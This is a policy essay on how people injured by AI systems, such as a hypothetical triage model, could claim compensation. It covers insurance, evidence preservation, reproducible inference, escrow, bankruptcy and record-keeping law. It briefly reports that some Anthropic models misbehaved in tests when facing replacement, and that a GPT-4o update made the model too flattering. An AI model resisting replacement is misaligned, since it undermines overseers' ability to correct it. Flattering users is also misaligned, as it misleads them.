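Trout tested whether the largest AI developers, which have far more money than the triage company, are also judgment-proof. The test was whether a developer could pay an unexpected $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that any single company can insure on the commercial market. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if more developers buy insurance, although the company did not fund the research.

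Using figures from mid-2025, Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, since each had net assets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because much of their value lay in staff and software that creditors cannot easily sell, and they would have needed more money from investors after a disaster. Such figures go out of date quickly. OpenAI had expected revenue of $13 billion in 2025. Fortune reported that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion by the end of November 2026, though the company was still making large losses.

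Trout concluded that a shortage of assets was not the main reason for carelessness at these companies, despite having expected it to be. Competition, overconfidence and the habit of discounting rare disasters seemed more important. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

Trout therefore recommends a "narrow" and "deep" insurance requirement. Only the few developers of the most advanced models would have to buy cover, and only for specified catastrophes, with a limit of at least $2 billion each. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, but the market would probably fail above $500 million. Trout therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten to make insurers create a joint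 pool if the developers do not. Developers could not use captives, which are insurance companies that a group owns to insure itself. At a 10 per cent premium, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, less than half a per cent of OpenAI's recent revenue.

Trout thinks a "broad" and "shallow" requirement would achieve much less. It would make many developers and deployers buy perhaps $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, with exclusions allowed. Trout expects that large developers would insure themselves through captives (insurers they own), and that other insurers would wait for claims before assessing the risk.

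A narrow insurance requirement seems right for sudden disasters, but it suits latent harm poorly. Trout defines catastrophes as acute events costing more than $100 million, so the requirement would not have covered the triage developer. Trout also acknowledges that regulation through insurance struggles with diffuse harm, long-tail risks and unclear causes. Trout expects customers to punish companies for many ordinary accidents, which leaves insurers less to add, but in the triage case the customer is the hospital, the injured person is a patient, and neither can see the flaw. A broad requirement with modest coverage limits would suit these harms better, provided the cover outlasted the company.

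The $20 billion test also assumes that claims must be paid now. A developer that could pay today may have sold its models and returned its money to investors by 2034. This is less likely for a large company, but a large group's size does not protect people harmed by a subsidiary that it later closes or sells.

### The nuclear model

American nuclear power has the best-known system of compulsory insurance for a dangerous technology. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes adapting four of its features for AI catastrophes:

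- strict liability, so that victims need not prove carelessness;
- exclusive liability, so that victims claim only against the operator (for AI, the developer);
- a cap on the total damages;
- compulsory insurance.

Bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so the cap is less generous to the industry than it sounds. A cap far above the developer's assets, combined with insurance up to the cap, would give victims more than an unlimited claim against a company with no money. The cap also helps insurers set premiums. Trout suggests that raising it much beyond $200 billion would probably not increase safety work.

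A single organisation, American Nuclear Insurers, provides the compulsory cover. Its engineers inspect power plants, and the results affect the premiums. The industry also has its own mutual insurer, whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also carries out inspections. When one power company did not act on the institute's safety warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive lost the job.

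Much of this depends on nuclear plants being few, easy to find and run by companies that expect to operate for decades. The most advanced AI developers are also few, so a similar pool might work for them. But medical triage tools, chatbots and hiring software come from many companies, some of which will be gone in five years, and no insurer could inspect all these products as closely as a reactor.

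Exclusive liability would be risky if lawmakers extended it from catastrophes to ordinary AI injuries. The triage patient could no longer sue the hospital, a reseller or a technology partner. If the developer had dissolved and its insurance had ended, she would have nobody to claim against. Limiting victims to one defendant is fair only if that defendant's insurance is certain to continue after the defendant is gone.

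### Would compulsory cover shut out small companies?

Requiring AI developers to post a bond would shut out some of them, as the bond rule did among the smallest Texas oil producers. Part of that effect was temporary, since the exit rate across all companies fell from 14.9 per cent in 2002 to 5.5 per cent in 2003, below its level before the rule.

Whether this was a loss depends on why those companies had been able to compete. A producer that never expects to plug its wells can charge less than one that does, and the public pays the difference. Boomhower found far fewer abandoned wells and only a small loss of output. An AI start-up gets the same kind of hidden subsidy when injured patients bear their own losses. Small companies have no special claim to that subsidy, and it lets careless start-ups undercut careful ones.

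The objection to requiring insurance is stronger where insurers cannot tell risky companies from new ones. Ordinary insurance against errors by technology companies costs between 0.3 and 3 per cent of the policy's limit each year, according to Trout, or $30,000 to $300,000 for $10 million of cover. At the 6 to 10 per cent that insurers mentioned for AI catastrophes, the same cover would cost $600,000 to $1 million. A start-up with good test results might pay the high rate because the insurer does not know how to interpret them. The requirement would then drive companies out of the market for being new, and hospitals would have fewer triage tools to choose from.

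The amount of insurance required could depend on how many people a system affects, so a developer running a trial in one clinic might need only a small policy, while one serving a hundred hospitals would need much more. A shared pool could insure start-ups that no commercial insurer will accept, and charge them less if they test their models properly. Large developers would have to contribute to the pool, or it would contain only the companies most likely to fail.

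These measures would still leave some start-ups unable to afford cover. That is probably acceptable for a tool that determines how soon a sick person sees a doctor, because a company that cannot pay for $10 million of insurance certainly cannot pay $10 million in damages. It would not be acceptable for a program that suggests recipes. Even a well-funded insurer pays only the claims that people can prove, so the patient would still have to show what the model did in year 2.

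## What evidence does a late claim need, and can escrow preserve it?

In year 8, the triage patient's lawyers would hire an expert to find out what the model recommended in year 2, why it did so, and what the developer knew about its errors. Logs can prove what the model recommended, and the developer's test reports are the best evidence of what it knew. The model weights mainly help explain why the error happened, and only if the expert also has the right software and settings.

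### What each record can prove

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists the evidence an investigator would want after an AI incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) matches types of evidence to possible causes. The table draws on both.

| Record | What it is | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| User logs | The input, the output, the time and the model version | What the model recommended for this patient |
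| Weights | The model's learned numbers | Whether the model makes the same error again, and for whom |
| Tokenizer | The program that cuts text into the pieces a language model reads | That a re-run gives the model the same input |
| Inference software | The program that runs the weights | That a re-run follows the original calculation |
| System prompt | Standing instructions added to every conversation | Whether the instructions caused the fault |
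| Filters and cut-offs | Code that blocks, changes or sorts the output | Whether the model's answer reached the user unchanged |
| Sampling settings | The rules for choosing among likely words, including the random seed | How much of the answer was down to chance |
| Evaluation records | The tests, their results and the decisions based on them | What the developer knew, and when |
| Training-data records | The sources of the data and what the model learned to predict | Why the flaw arose |

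Unlike a simple scoring model, a chatbot has a system prompt and sampling settings, which can matter more than the weights. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed a change to the system prompt, so an investigator who had only the weights would probably have found nothing wrong.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they disappear. The contents of a processor's memory may be gone before the next request. The full text that a language model received, including the system prompt and any documents the software looked up, usually disappears when the request ends unless someone saved it. Logs last as long as the operator keeps them. Weights and training data last longest, but the developer usually holds them, and an injured person cannot get them.

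Logs are often kept only briefly. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing under normal circumstances. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer where harm is more likely or more serious. The law sets minimum retention periods for some systems, but even two years would be far too short for the triage patient.

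A court can order a company to keep its logs, but normally only once there is a lawsuit. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* describes such an order in a copyright case against OpenAI. The court ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September 2025, though the company had to keep those it had already set aside. The publishers now allege that OpenAI deleted ChatGPT conversations and have asked the judge to punish it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The publishers knew early on that they had a claim, but the triage patient could not have asked for such an order until year 8.

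Even if the logs and the weights survive, the expert has to show that those weights produced the logged outputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a dated and verifiable record that links an output to the exact model version, settings and data behind it. Without one, the expert may test a version that never scored the patient. General Motors' investigators faced a similar problem after an engineer changed the ignition switch but not its part number.

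### What the developer knew

Suppose the expert runs thousands of old cases through the year-2 weights and confirms that the model missed more urgent patients in her group than in the others. That is good evidence of a defect, but the result would be the same whether the developer had never compared the groups or had compared them and sold the model anyway. Only evaluation records, emails or witnesses can show which happened.

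These records can also protect a careful developer. If it compared the groups in year 1 using the best data it could get and found no difference, the test report would be its best defence against a claim of negligence.

Change logs, which record what a developer changed in each version, are useful when no single decision looks careless. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model too flattering. The company later wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. A change log with test results would show whether the developer had tested the changes in combination.

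A developer that must preserve only the results of tests it ran has a reason to run fewer tests. A deposit agreement could address this by listing the required tests in advance, such as measuring error rates for each group of patients. A missing result would then be evidence that the developer had skipped the test.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

An expert who has every record in the table may still get a different answer when rerunning a language model. This can happen even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word or part of a word.

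This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer keeps only three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. In a language model, such differences are usually harmless, but they can decide which of two almost equally likely words comes next, and everything after that word may then change.

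The order of the additions depends partly on how busy the server is, because the server processes several people's requests together and its software adjusts the calculation to the size of the batch. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

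When the researchers fixed the order of the calculations, all 1,000 answers were the same, but the model ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, the improved version of their method took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26. SGLang, another widely used program for running models, now has a similar option. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), one test produced 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in the new mode.

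The hardware a model runs on can also change its output. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. With a more precise 32-bit format, the variation disappeared. In one example, "know" had a 49.75 per cent chance of being the next word in one run and "have" had 43.91 per cent, but in another run "have" was ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point.

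By year 8, the processors that ran the triage model in year 2 may be hard to find. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that made the linear layers, which do most of a language model's calculations, give identical results on three generations of Nvidia processors. The method does not yet cover every part of the model.

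They also found that one model's software automatically put the current date into the system prompt. When tests ran across two calendar days, up to 37.6 per cent of the prompts gave different answers on different processors, although the answers would otherwise have matched. An investigator who re-runs an old conversation must therefore restore the original date, and needs a log of the exact text the model received.

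### What repeated runs can show

The original log remains the best evidence of what happened. *NovaFabric* (2026) distinguishes between reconstructing a past run from its stored outputs, which can be exact, and running the model again, which may not be. A reconstruction can show that the model marked the patient as non-urgent. The expert has to run the model again to find out whether it would have done so without the flaw.

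One run of a language model is weak evidence, so the expert would need many. Yuan and colleagues recommend repeated runs for measuring a model's accuracy, reporting the average and the margin of error. Suppose the triage tool is a language model, and its year-2 version marks the patient as non-urgent in 970 of 1,000 runs, while a version without the flaw does so in 40. The margin of error is about one percentage point in each case, so the flaw very probably changed her result. If the counts were 520 and 480, the flaw would have made little difference to her result.

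For a model that only produces a score, rounding errors can change the decision only when the score is near the cut-off. If the hospital treated scores above 0.50 as urgent and the patient scored 0.31, a tiny rounding error could not have changed the result. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) proposes measuring how much a language model's probabilities vary between runs. A similar measurement could show whether a score was close enough to the cut-off for rounding to change the decision.

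Having the weights makes these tests much more reliable. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) found that a model run locally, one request at a time and with a fixed seed, replayed exactly. For models that a company hosts for many users, it instead reports how often the replay takes the same action.

The expert must also check that the surviving weights are the right ones. *DiFR* (2025) introduces Token-DiFR, a method that compares logged text with what a trusted copy of the model would produce from the same random seed. With 300 tokens of output, it almost perfectly distinguished a full model from one compressed to four-bit numbers. It could therefore help show whether a set of weights produced a logged answer, if the developer recorded the seed.

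If the system looked up live information, such as a clinic's waiting time, the expert also needs the value it received. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) suggests recording that value and feeding it back in during a replay. This makes the run repeatable but does not prove that the waiting time was correct.

Repeated runs help much less with a companion chatbot, so the transcript is the most important evidence. If a safer version gives a different reply on the third day, nobody knows what the user would have written next, and an expert therefore cannot replay the remaining months of the conversation.

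### How escrow works

Escrow means depositing material with a third party that releases it only when agreed conditions are met. Businesses have long used it for the source code of software they depend on, and some companies now offer it for AI. This commercial escrow keeps a paying customer's system running. Evidentiary escrow would preserve evidence for injured people and investigators, so it would need different terms at almost every step.

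| Step | Commercial escrow | Evidentiary escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | What the customer needs to run the system | The same, plus logs, evaluation records and change logs |
| Verification | The agent checks that the system works | The agent also checks that it reproduces logged results |
| Updates | The deposit follows the current system | The agent adds each new version and keeps the old ones |
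| Release conditions | The supplier fails or stops supporting the system | A court order, a regulator's demand or a credible injury claim |
| Access | The customer receives a copy to run | An expert tests the model under supervision |
| Destruction | After the contract ends | After the last deadline for claims |

*What is AI escrow?*, a guide from Codekeeper, which sells the service, describes how commercial escrow works. The supplier, the customer and the escrow agent sign a contract. The supplier deposits the weights, prompts, settings and passwords needed to run the system, and software copies any changes every day. At the highest level of verification, engineers rebuild the system from the deposit and run it in isolation. If the supplier fails, the customer asks for a release. The agent notifies the supplier, gives it time to dispute the request and then delivers the material. A contract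 can also allow release after a steep price rise or the withdrawal of a particular model version.

With such a contract, the hospital could have kept the triage model running after the developer dissolved in year 4. But the patient needs the version from year 2, and daily updates to the deposit might have overwritten it unless the contract required the agent to keep old versions. The hospital would normally receive the material only to run its own system, so the patient might need a court order before her expert could test it. The hospital is also a possible defendant, so it has little reason to help her.

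An evidentiary escrow agent has to verify the deposit at the start, because by year 8 nobody may be left to correct a missing tokenizer or the wrong weights. The agent could run a few hundred logged cases and compare the results with the logs. The agreement also needs a destruction date. Ten years after a version's last use would match many product-liability deadlines, and 25 years would match Europe's limit for injuries that are slow to appear. The agent would have to keep anything a pending claim needed past that date, but privacy is a good reason not to keep other patient logs any longer.

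Some developers do not have the whole model to deposit. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, describes companies that own only the fine-tuning they added to another company's closed model. If the triage developer had worked this way, its deposit would be of little use unless the underlying model's supplier had also preserved the right version.

### Can bankruptcy block the release?

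Most escrow contracts let the escrow agent release the deposited material if the supplier becomes insolvent, but American bankruptcy law may prevent it. Section 365(e) of the Bankruptcy Code generally stops a contract from changing a bankrupt company's rights just because the company is insolvent or has filed for bankruptcy. The filing also automatically halts attempts to take the company's property without the court's permission. The bankrupt developer, or a trustee managing its property, could therefore argue that the escrow agent must not hand over the model.

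If a bankrupt company abandons a licence of its intellectual property, section 365(n) lets the customer keep using the property as long as it keeps paying the agreed fees. This protection extends to agreements that supplement the licence, which should include a well-drafted escrow contract. Lawyers also advise customers to make the supplier's failure to support the product a separate reason for releasing the escrowed material, so that release does not depend on the bankruptcy itself.

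How this works for AI is less certain. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains that the Code's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets, patented inventions and copyright works, but only to the extent that other laws protect them. Weights that a developer kept secret would probably qualify as trade secrets. But a hospital that used the model over the internet may have no licence to it. Chafetz and colleagues describe businesses in that position as holding only a contractual right of access. Morgan Lewis found virtually no bankruptcy cases about AI assets, so courts have had little opportunity to settle these questions.

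The patient has no licence, so section 365(n) does not protect her. Evidentiary escrow could avoid much of the difficulty if the agent released the evidence on a court order or a credible claim, whether or not the developer was bankrupt. The developer would also have to give the agent ownership of the deposited copy and pay the fees in advance when it first supplied the model. Otherwise a trustee could claim the copy as the developer's property, or stop paying for its storage.

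A court approving a sale like Character.AI's could let an escrow agent keep a copy of the evidence. Someone would have to request this before the sale, however, and users who have not yet discovered their injuries cannot do so. The buyer could still object that the copy threatens its trade secrets.

### What ten years would cost

A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. Amazon's list price for standard cloud storage has long been about 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month. At that rate, storing a terabyte costs about $23 a month, or $2,760 over ten years. Slower archive storage costs about a twentieth as much.

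Keeping the model usable costs more than storing it. The table adds some rough assumptions about the other expenses.

| Expense | Assumption | Ten-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Three copies at 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month | $8,280 |
| Hardware | 16 rented processors for one day a year, at $3 an hour each | $11,520 |
| Software upkeep | Two days of an engineer's time a year, at $1,500 a day | $30,000 |
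| Security and audits | $10,000 a year | $100,000 |
| Total | | $149,800 |

The yearly test run is there because old inference software may not work on new processors, which is much easier to fix in year 3 than in year 8. Storage is less than 6 per cent of the total. The security budget is the least certain figure, and $10,000 a year would be enough only for a model that could do little damage if someone stole it.

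Frequent updates also raise storage costs. A developer that released a new one-terabyte version every month for ten years would deposit 120 versions. Storing one copy of each for ten years would cost $331,200. If most updates changed only part of the model, the agent could save space by storing just the changes.

Many specialised models are far smaller. A model with seven billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes and would cost about $39 to store for ten years, so cost is a weak reason not to preserve a small triage model.

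### The danger of another copy

The main objection to escrow is that every copy can be stolen. Suppose each storage site has a 1 per cent chance a year of having its copy stolen. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft is about 10 per cent with one site and 26 per cent with three, if the risks are independent. A thief could sell the model, remove its safety features or study it to find inputs that cause errors in later versions. Stolen logs could expose patients' illnesses or children's private conversations.

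An escrow agent can reduce these risks by encrypting the deposit and dividing the key among five people, so that at least three of them must cooperate to open it. It can also let experts test the model on its premises and take away only the results. Ezell and colleagues suggest similar on-site access for investigators of serious incidents. But someone who opens the deposit lawfully can still copy it, and a model must be decrypted, or at least accessible to the processor, while it runs.

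Whether escrow is worth the risk of theft depends on the model. Full deposits seem sensible for a triage model, because its theft would mostly harm whoever owned the business, and patients may have no other way to prove their claims. They seem much harder to justify for the most capable general-purpose models. A stolen one might help criminals attack computer systems around the world, and an ordinary escrow agent would struggle to keep out a determined government or criminal group.

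### Fingerprints and proofs instead of copies

A developer can prove some things about a file without giving anyone a copy. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one of a model's weights changes the hash, and nobody can work out the weights from it. If the developer published the hash of the triage model in year 2, anyone who had the file in year 8 could show that it was the same version.

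A commitment is a closely related cryptographic tool. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the example of an insurance company whose model has passed an audit. The commitment reveals nothing about the model, but it prevents the company from later passing off a different model as the one it committed to. A developer could seal its test results in the same way. For short records, this is safer than a plain hash, because an outsider could find a one-line result by hashing every likely answer. A commitment prevents this by mixing in a secret random number, which the developer must keep to open the commitment later.

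The checking procedure in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* lets anyone test an earlier claim without the developer's help, if they have both the public record and the files behind the claim. A hash of those files is not enough, because no one can recover a lost file from its hash.

Another proposal, made in 2026, is proof of retention. The developer registers a model's fingerprint when it archives the file, then regularly publishes a short mathematical proof that it still has the file. The proof reveals nothing about the weights, and it doesn't require a new copy that thieves could target. Such a test could work by dividing the file into blocks and asking the developer to prove it still has a random selection of them. If the developer had lost 1 per cent of the blocks, checking 500 at random would detect the loss more than 99 per cent of the time.

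The proof shows only that the developer still has the file it registered. A dishonest developer could register a file full of zeros and keep it, so an auditor would first have to confirm that the registered file was the model in use.

Hashes and proofs of retention don't preserve a file if its holder disappears, so someone else has to have a copy after the developer has gone. When the triage developer dissolves in year 4, its proofs stop and the last copy may be gone. If so, the public would know roughly when it was lost, but the patient would have nothing to test. A missed proof could serve as a warning if a liquidator or buyer still had the file and someone had the power to make them keep it. The hash from year 2 would then help to show that they had kept the right version.

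### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all models it had released publicly, and of all models it used significantly inside the company from then on. The promise lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company" (*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, 2025). In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi reported seeing nothing comparable from other AI companies.

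Anthropic gave four reasons for its promise to preserve model weights, none of them about helping injured people: some models had misbehaved in tests when facing replacement, some users valued particular models, researchers could learn from old ones, and the models might have interests that deserve consideration. Anthropic also interviews each model it retires and keeps the answers with a report on the model's use. The commitment covers the weights and these reports, but an investigator would also need user logs, system prompts and the original inference software.

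Keeping weights is also different from letting people use them. Anthropic retired its Claude Opus 3 model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to others on request. Anthropic explained in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it was not promising this for every model, because the cost rises with each one it keeps running. An outside expert can therefore test Opus 3 but may not be able to test another retired model.

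The promise does not last long enough to help with a claim discovered after a developer has closed. If the triage developer had made the same promise, it would have expired in year 4, four years before the patient learned that she might have a claim. The effect of an asset sale is also unclear, because the company that made the promise could survive as a shell while the buyer took the weights. A developer could close this gap by agreeing in advance who would receive the weights when it dissolved, and by paying for their storage while it still had money.

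## What records does the law require, and does the duty outlive the company?

The law may require a developer to keep records even if it has made no promise like Anthropic's. The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed duties and, unlike the newer American laws, has a rule for developers that go bankrupt or close. But it does not require anyone to keep model weights, and it allows the triage patient's logs to be deleted long before year 8.

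### The file a European provider must keep

The AI Act calls a company that supplies an AI system under its own name a provider. Its main record duties cover high-risk systems, which include emergency triage software, many medical devices and tools for hiring or lending. Under *Article 18*, the provider must keep certain documents available to national authorities for ten years:

- the system's technical documentation;
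- a description of the provider's quality management, meaning its procedures for design, testing and correction;
- any decisions by an outside certifier, and the changes that the certifier approved;
- the provider's declaration that the system complies with EU law.

The technical documentation would help the triage patient most. An annex to the Act requires it to include design choices, the origin of the training data, signed and dated test reports, and the system's accuracy for the specific groups it is meant to serve. The developer would have to record how well the model worked for her group or leave a gap in a required document, and either would be good evidence of what it had checked. But the annex does not require the weights, so an expert could not rerun the model from the complete file alone.

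The ten years begin when the provider places the system on the market. The Act defines this as first making it available in the EU, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the system injures someone in year 9, the provider may have to keep the file for only one more year.

High-risk systems must also record logs automatically. Taylor Wessing's *obligations on providers* gives six months as the minimum period for keeping them. Article 19 applies this minimum to providers and Article 26 to deployers, but only for logs under their control. The period must suit the system's purpose, so a hospital may need to keep logs for longer, though privacy law can limit how long. The Act lists the contents of a log in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. A triage log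 might therefore record that the model ran but not the symptoms it was given.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. Article 53 requires their developers to document training, testing and evaluation results for the European Commission's AI Office, but doesn't say how long they must keep the documentation. OpenAI and several other large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that commits them to keeping it for ten years. Article 54 requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who must also keep a copy for ten years. If an American developer dissolves, its representative may therefore still have the documentation, but a French developer may have no representative holding a copy. Free and open-source models are exempt from most of these requirements unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic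 risk.

### What happens to the file when the provider closes

Article 18(2) requires each EU country to "determine conditions" for keeping the file on a high-risk AI system available if a provider or representative based there goes bankrupt or closes during the ten-year retention period. Each country can decide who keeps the file, where, and at whose expense.

The clause covers only the documents listed above, so it does not protect logs, weights or emails. It preserves those documents for authorities, not for injured people. The patient may get some help from a public body that enforces discrimination law, because that body can request the documents it needs through the regulator that supervises AI products. But she has no right to the file herself, and the disclosure rules in the EU's Product Liability Directive apply to defendants. A liquidator usually would not be one.

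Germany has already acted on the clause in its law implementing the AI Act, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). Under Section 18, if a provider, or a representative based in Germany, ceases business, whoever is responsible for liquidating or dissolving the company takes over the duty to keep the file.

Naming a responsible person is an improvement, but the sentence leaves much unclear. Unlike the EU clause, the German one does not mention bankruptcy, so an insolvency administrator who keeps the business running until a sale could argue that the business has not ceased. A liquidator may finish in a year or two, while the duty can last for most of a decade. German company law requires a liquidated limited company to hand its books to a shareholder or another custodian for ten years. That custodian could hold the AI file too, but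 section 18 does not provide for this.

The German law also provides no money for storage. The government estimated, when it sent its draft to parliament in March 2026, that the law would cost businesses nothing because their obligations came directly from the EU (Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026)). The law's own list of fines does not include section 18. The AI Act lets authorities fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover for failing to keep the file, but it is unclear whether they can also fine a liquidator who was never the provider.

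A sale before liquidation can leave the liquidator without the records. The triage developer's test reports may have gone to the buyer in year 3, and Section 18 does not expressly entitle a liquidator to get them back. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a buyer that puts its own name or trade mark on a high-risk system becomes its provider in place of the seller. The seller must then co-operate and pass on the necessary information, and since the 2026 amendments authorities can fine it for refusing. But the Act does not make clear whether the new provider must keep the file on a version it has since replaced. A sale contract could settle this by requiring the buyer to keep the file for the full ten years.

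### How the 2026 amendments moved the dates

None of the duties for high-risk AI systems applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
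| Regulated products and their safety components, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market on the starting date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the amendments, the exemption covers the type and model, not just the copies already sold. If one hospital buys a triage system in November 2027, the developer can keep selling the same design to other hospitals for years without keeping the Article 18 file. This rewards an early launch and gives the developer a reason to avoid redesigning a system that needs it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

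The amendments may also reduce the duties for medical AI. By August 2027, the Commission must identify cases in which existing product law already protects people equally well. In those cases it may limit several parts of the AI Act, including the rules on documents and logs.

### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and send summaries of certain risk assessments to the state. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must then keep the full text for five years. The law does not require developers to keep weights, user logs or complete test results. The state would still have the summaries and incident reports after the company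 ceased to exist, though they are exempt from California's public-records law.

New York's RAISE Act nearly required much better evidence. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made large developers keep test results detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, for as long as a model was in use plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's wording and has no such requirement. It does require large developers to tell a new state office who owns them, which should make it easier to trace the company after a sale.

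Congress has not passed a general law on AI records. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request. The bill is meant for testing dangerous models, but a government copy could also outlast the developer.

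OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law based on the California and New York acts and a similar measure in Illinois. Its minimum requirements include yearly audits, incident reports and security for unreleased weights, but they don't set a period for keeping records or plan for a developer that fails. The federal law would also override state laws on the same risks, so California's five-year rule would disappear unless Congress copied it. OpenAI also proposes that a federal agency evaluate the most capable models before release, and the agency's results would still exist after a developer had closed.

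| Law | Who keeps what | For how long | If the keeper fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk documents | The provider keeps technical and quality documents | Ten years from first supply | Each country must make a rule |
| EU AI Act, logs | Providers and deployers keep the logs they control | At least six months | No rule |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The developer keeps technical documentation; a foreign developer's EU representative keeps a copy | Ten years for the representative; no fixed period for the developer | The representative's copy may survive |
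| German implementing law | The liquidator keeps the high-risk documents | The rest of the ten years | No rule if the liquidator fails too |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers keep the full text of documents they redacted | Five years | No rule |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as California | Five years | No rule for the records |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | The Department of Energy receives code, data and weights on request | Not fixed | The department's copy may survive |

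Negligence law gives American developers another reason to keep records. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary standards for managing AI risk can carry legal weight, because courts ask what was reasonable and not only what was common. Their example is a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner negligent for not carrying a working radio receiver, even though few tugboats had one. They also cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers suggesting that good records of risk management can make a company less likely to lose in court and easier to insure. This reason is much weaker for a company that expects to close before anyone sues it.

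### When another law demands deletion

A developer may also have a legal duty to destroy the same evidence. Under European privacy law, companies may keep personal data only as long as they need it, and people can often have theirs erased. An exception covers data needed for legal claims, but a company cannot use it to keep everyone's data indefinitely in case somebody sues.

The AI Act's new Article 4a lets developers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias when no other data would do. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, and they may not give other parties access to it. A triage developer that relied on Article 4a could keep the results of its comparison between groups, but it could not place the patient data used to produce them in escrow.

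In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to destroy models as well as data, and Jones describes two cases. Everalbum, which ran a photo app, had to destroy models and algorithms built with its users' biometric information. In 2022, WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo, which offered a weight-loss programme for children, had to destroy specified children's data and any models built with information from children under 13. The aim is to stop a company from profiting from data it should never have used.

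Jones wants the court in Character.AI's bankruptcy to consider the same remedy. Deleting children's chats does not necessarily remove what a model learned from them, and someone may still be able to extract personal details from the weights. European data protection authorities have also named deleting a model as a possible remedy. But a chatbot's weights may be evidence for the children whose data it learned from, if they later claim that its conversations harmed them.

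According to the states' court filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. Those records could help a court decide which models a deletion order should cover. Even after the models were gone, the records could help a claimant show how the company had used children's chats.

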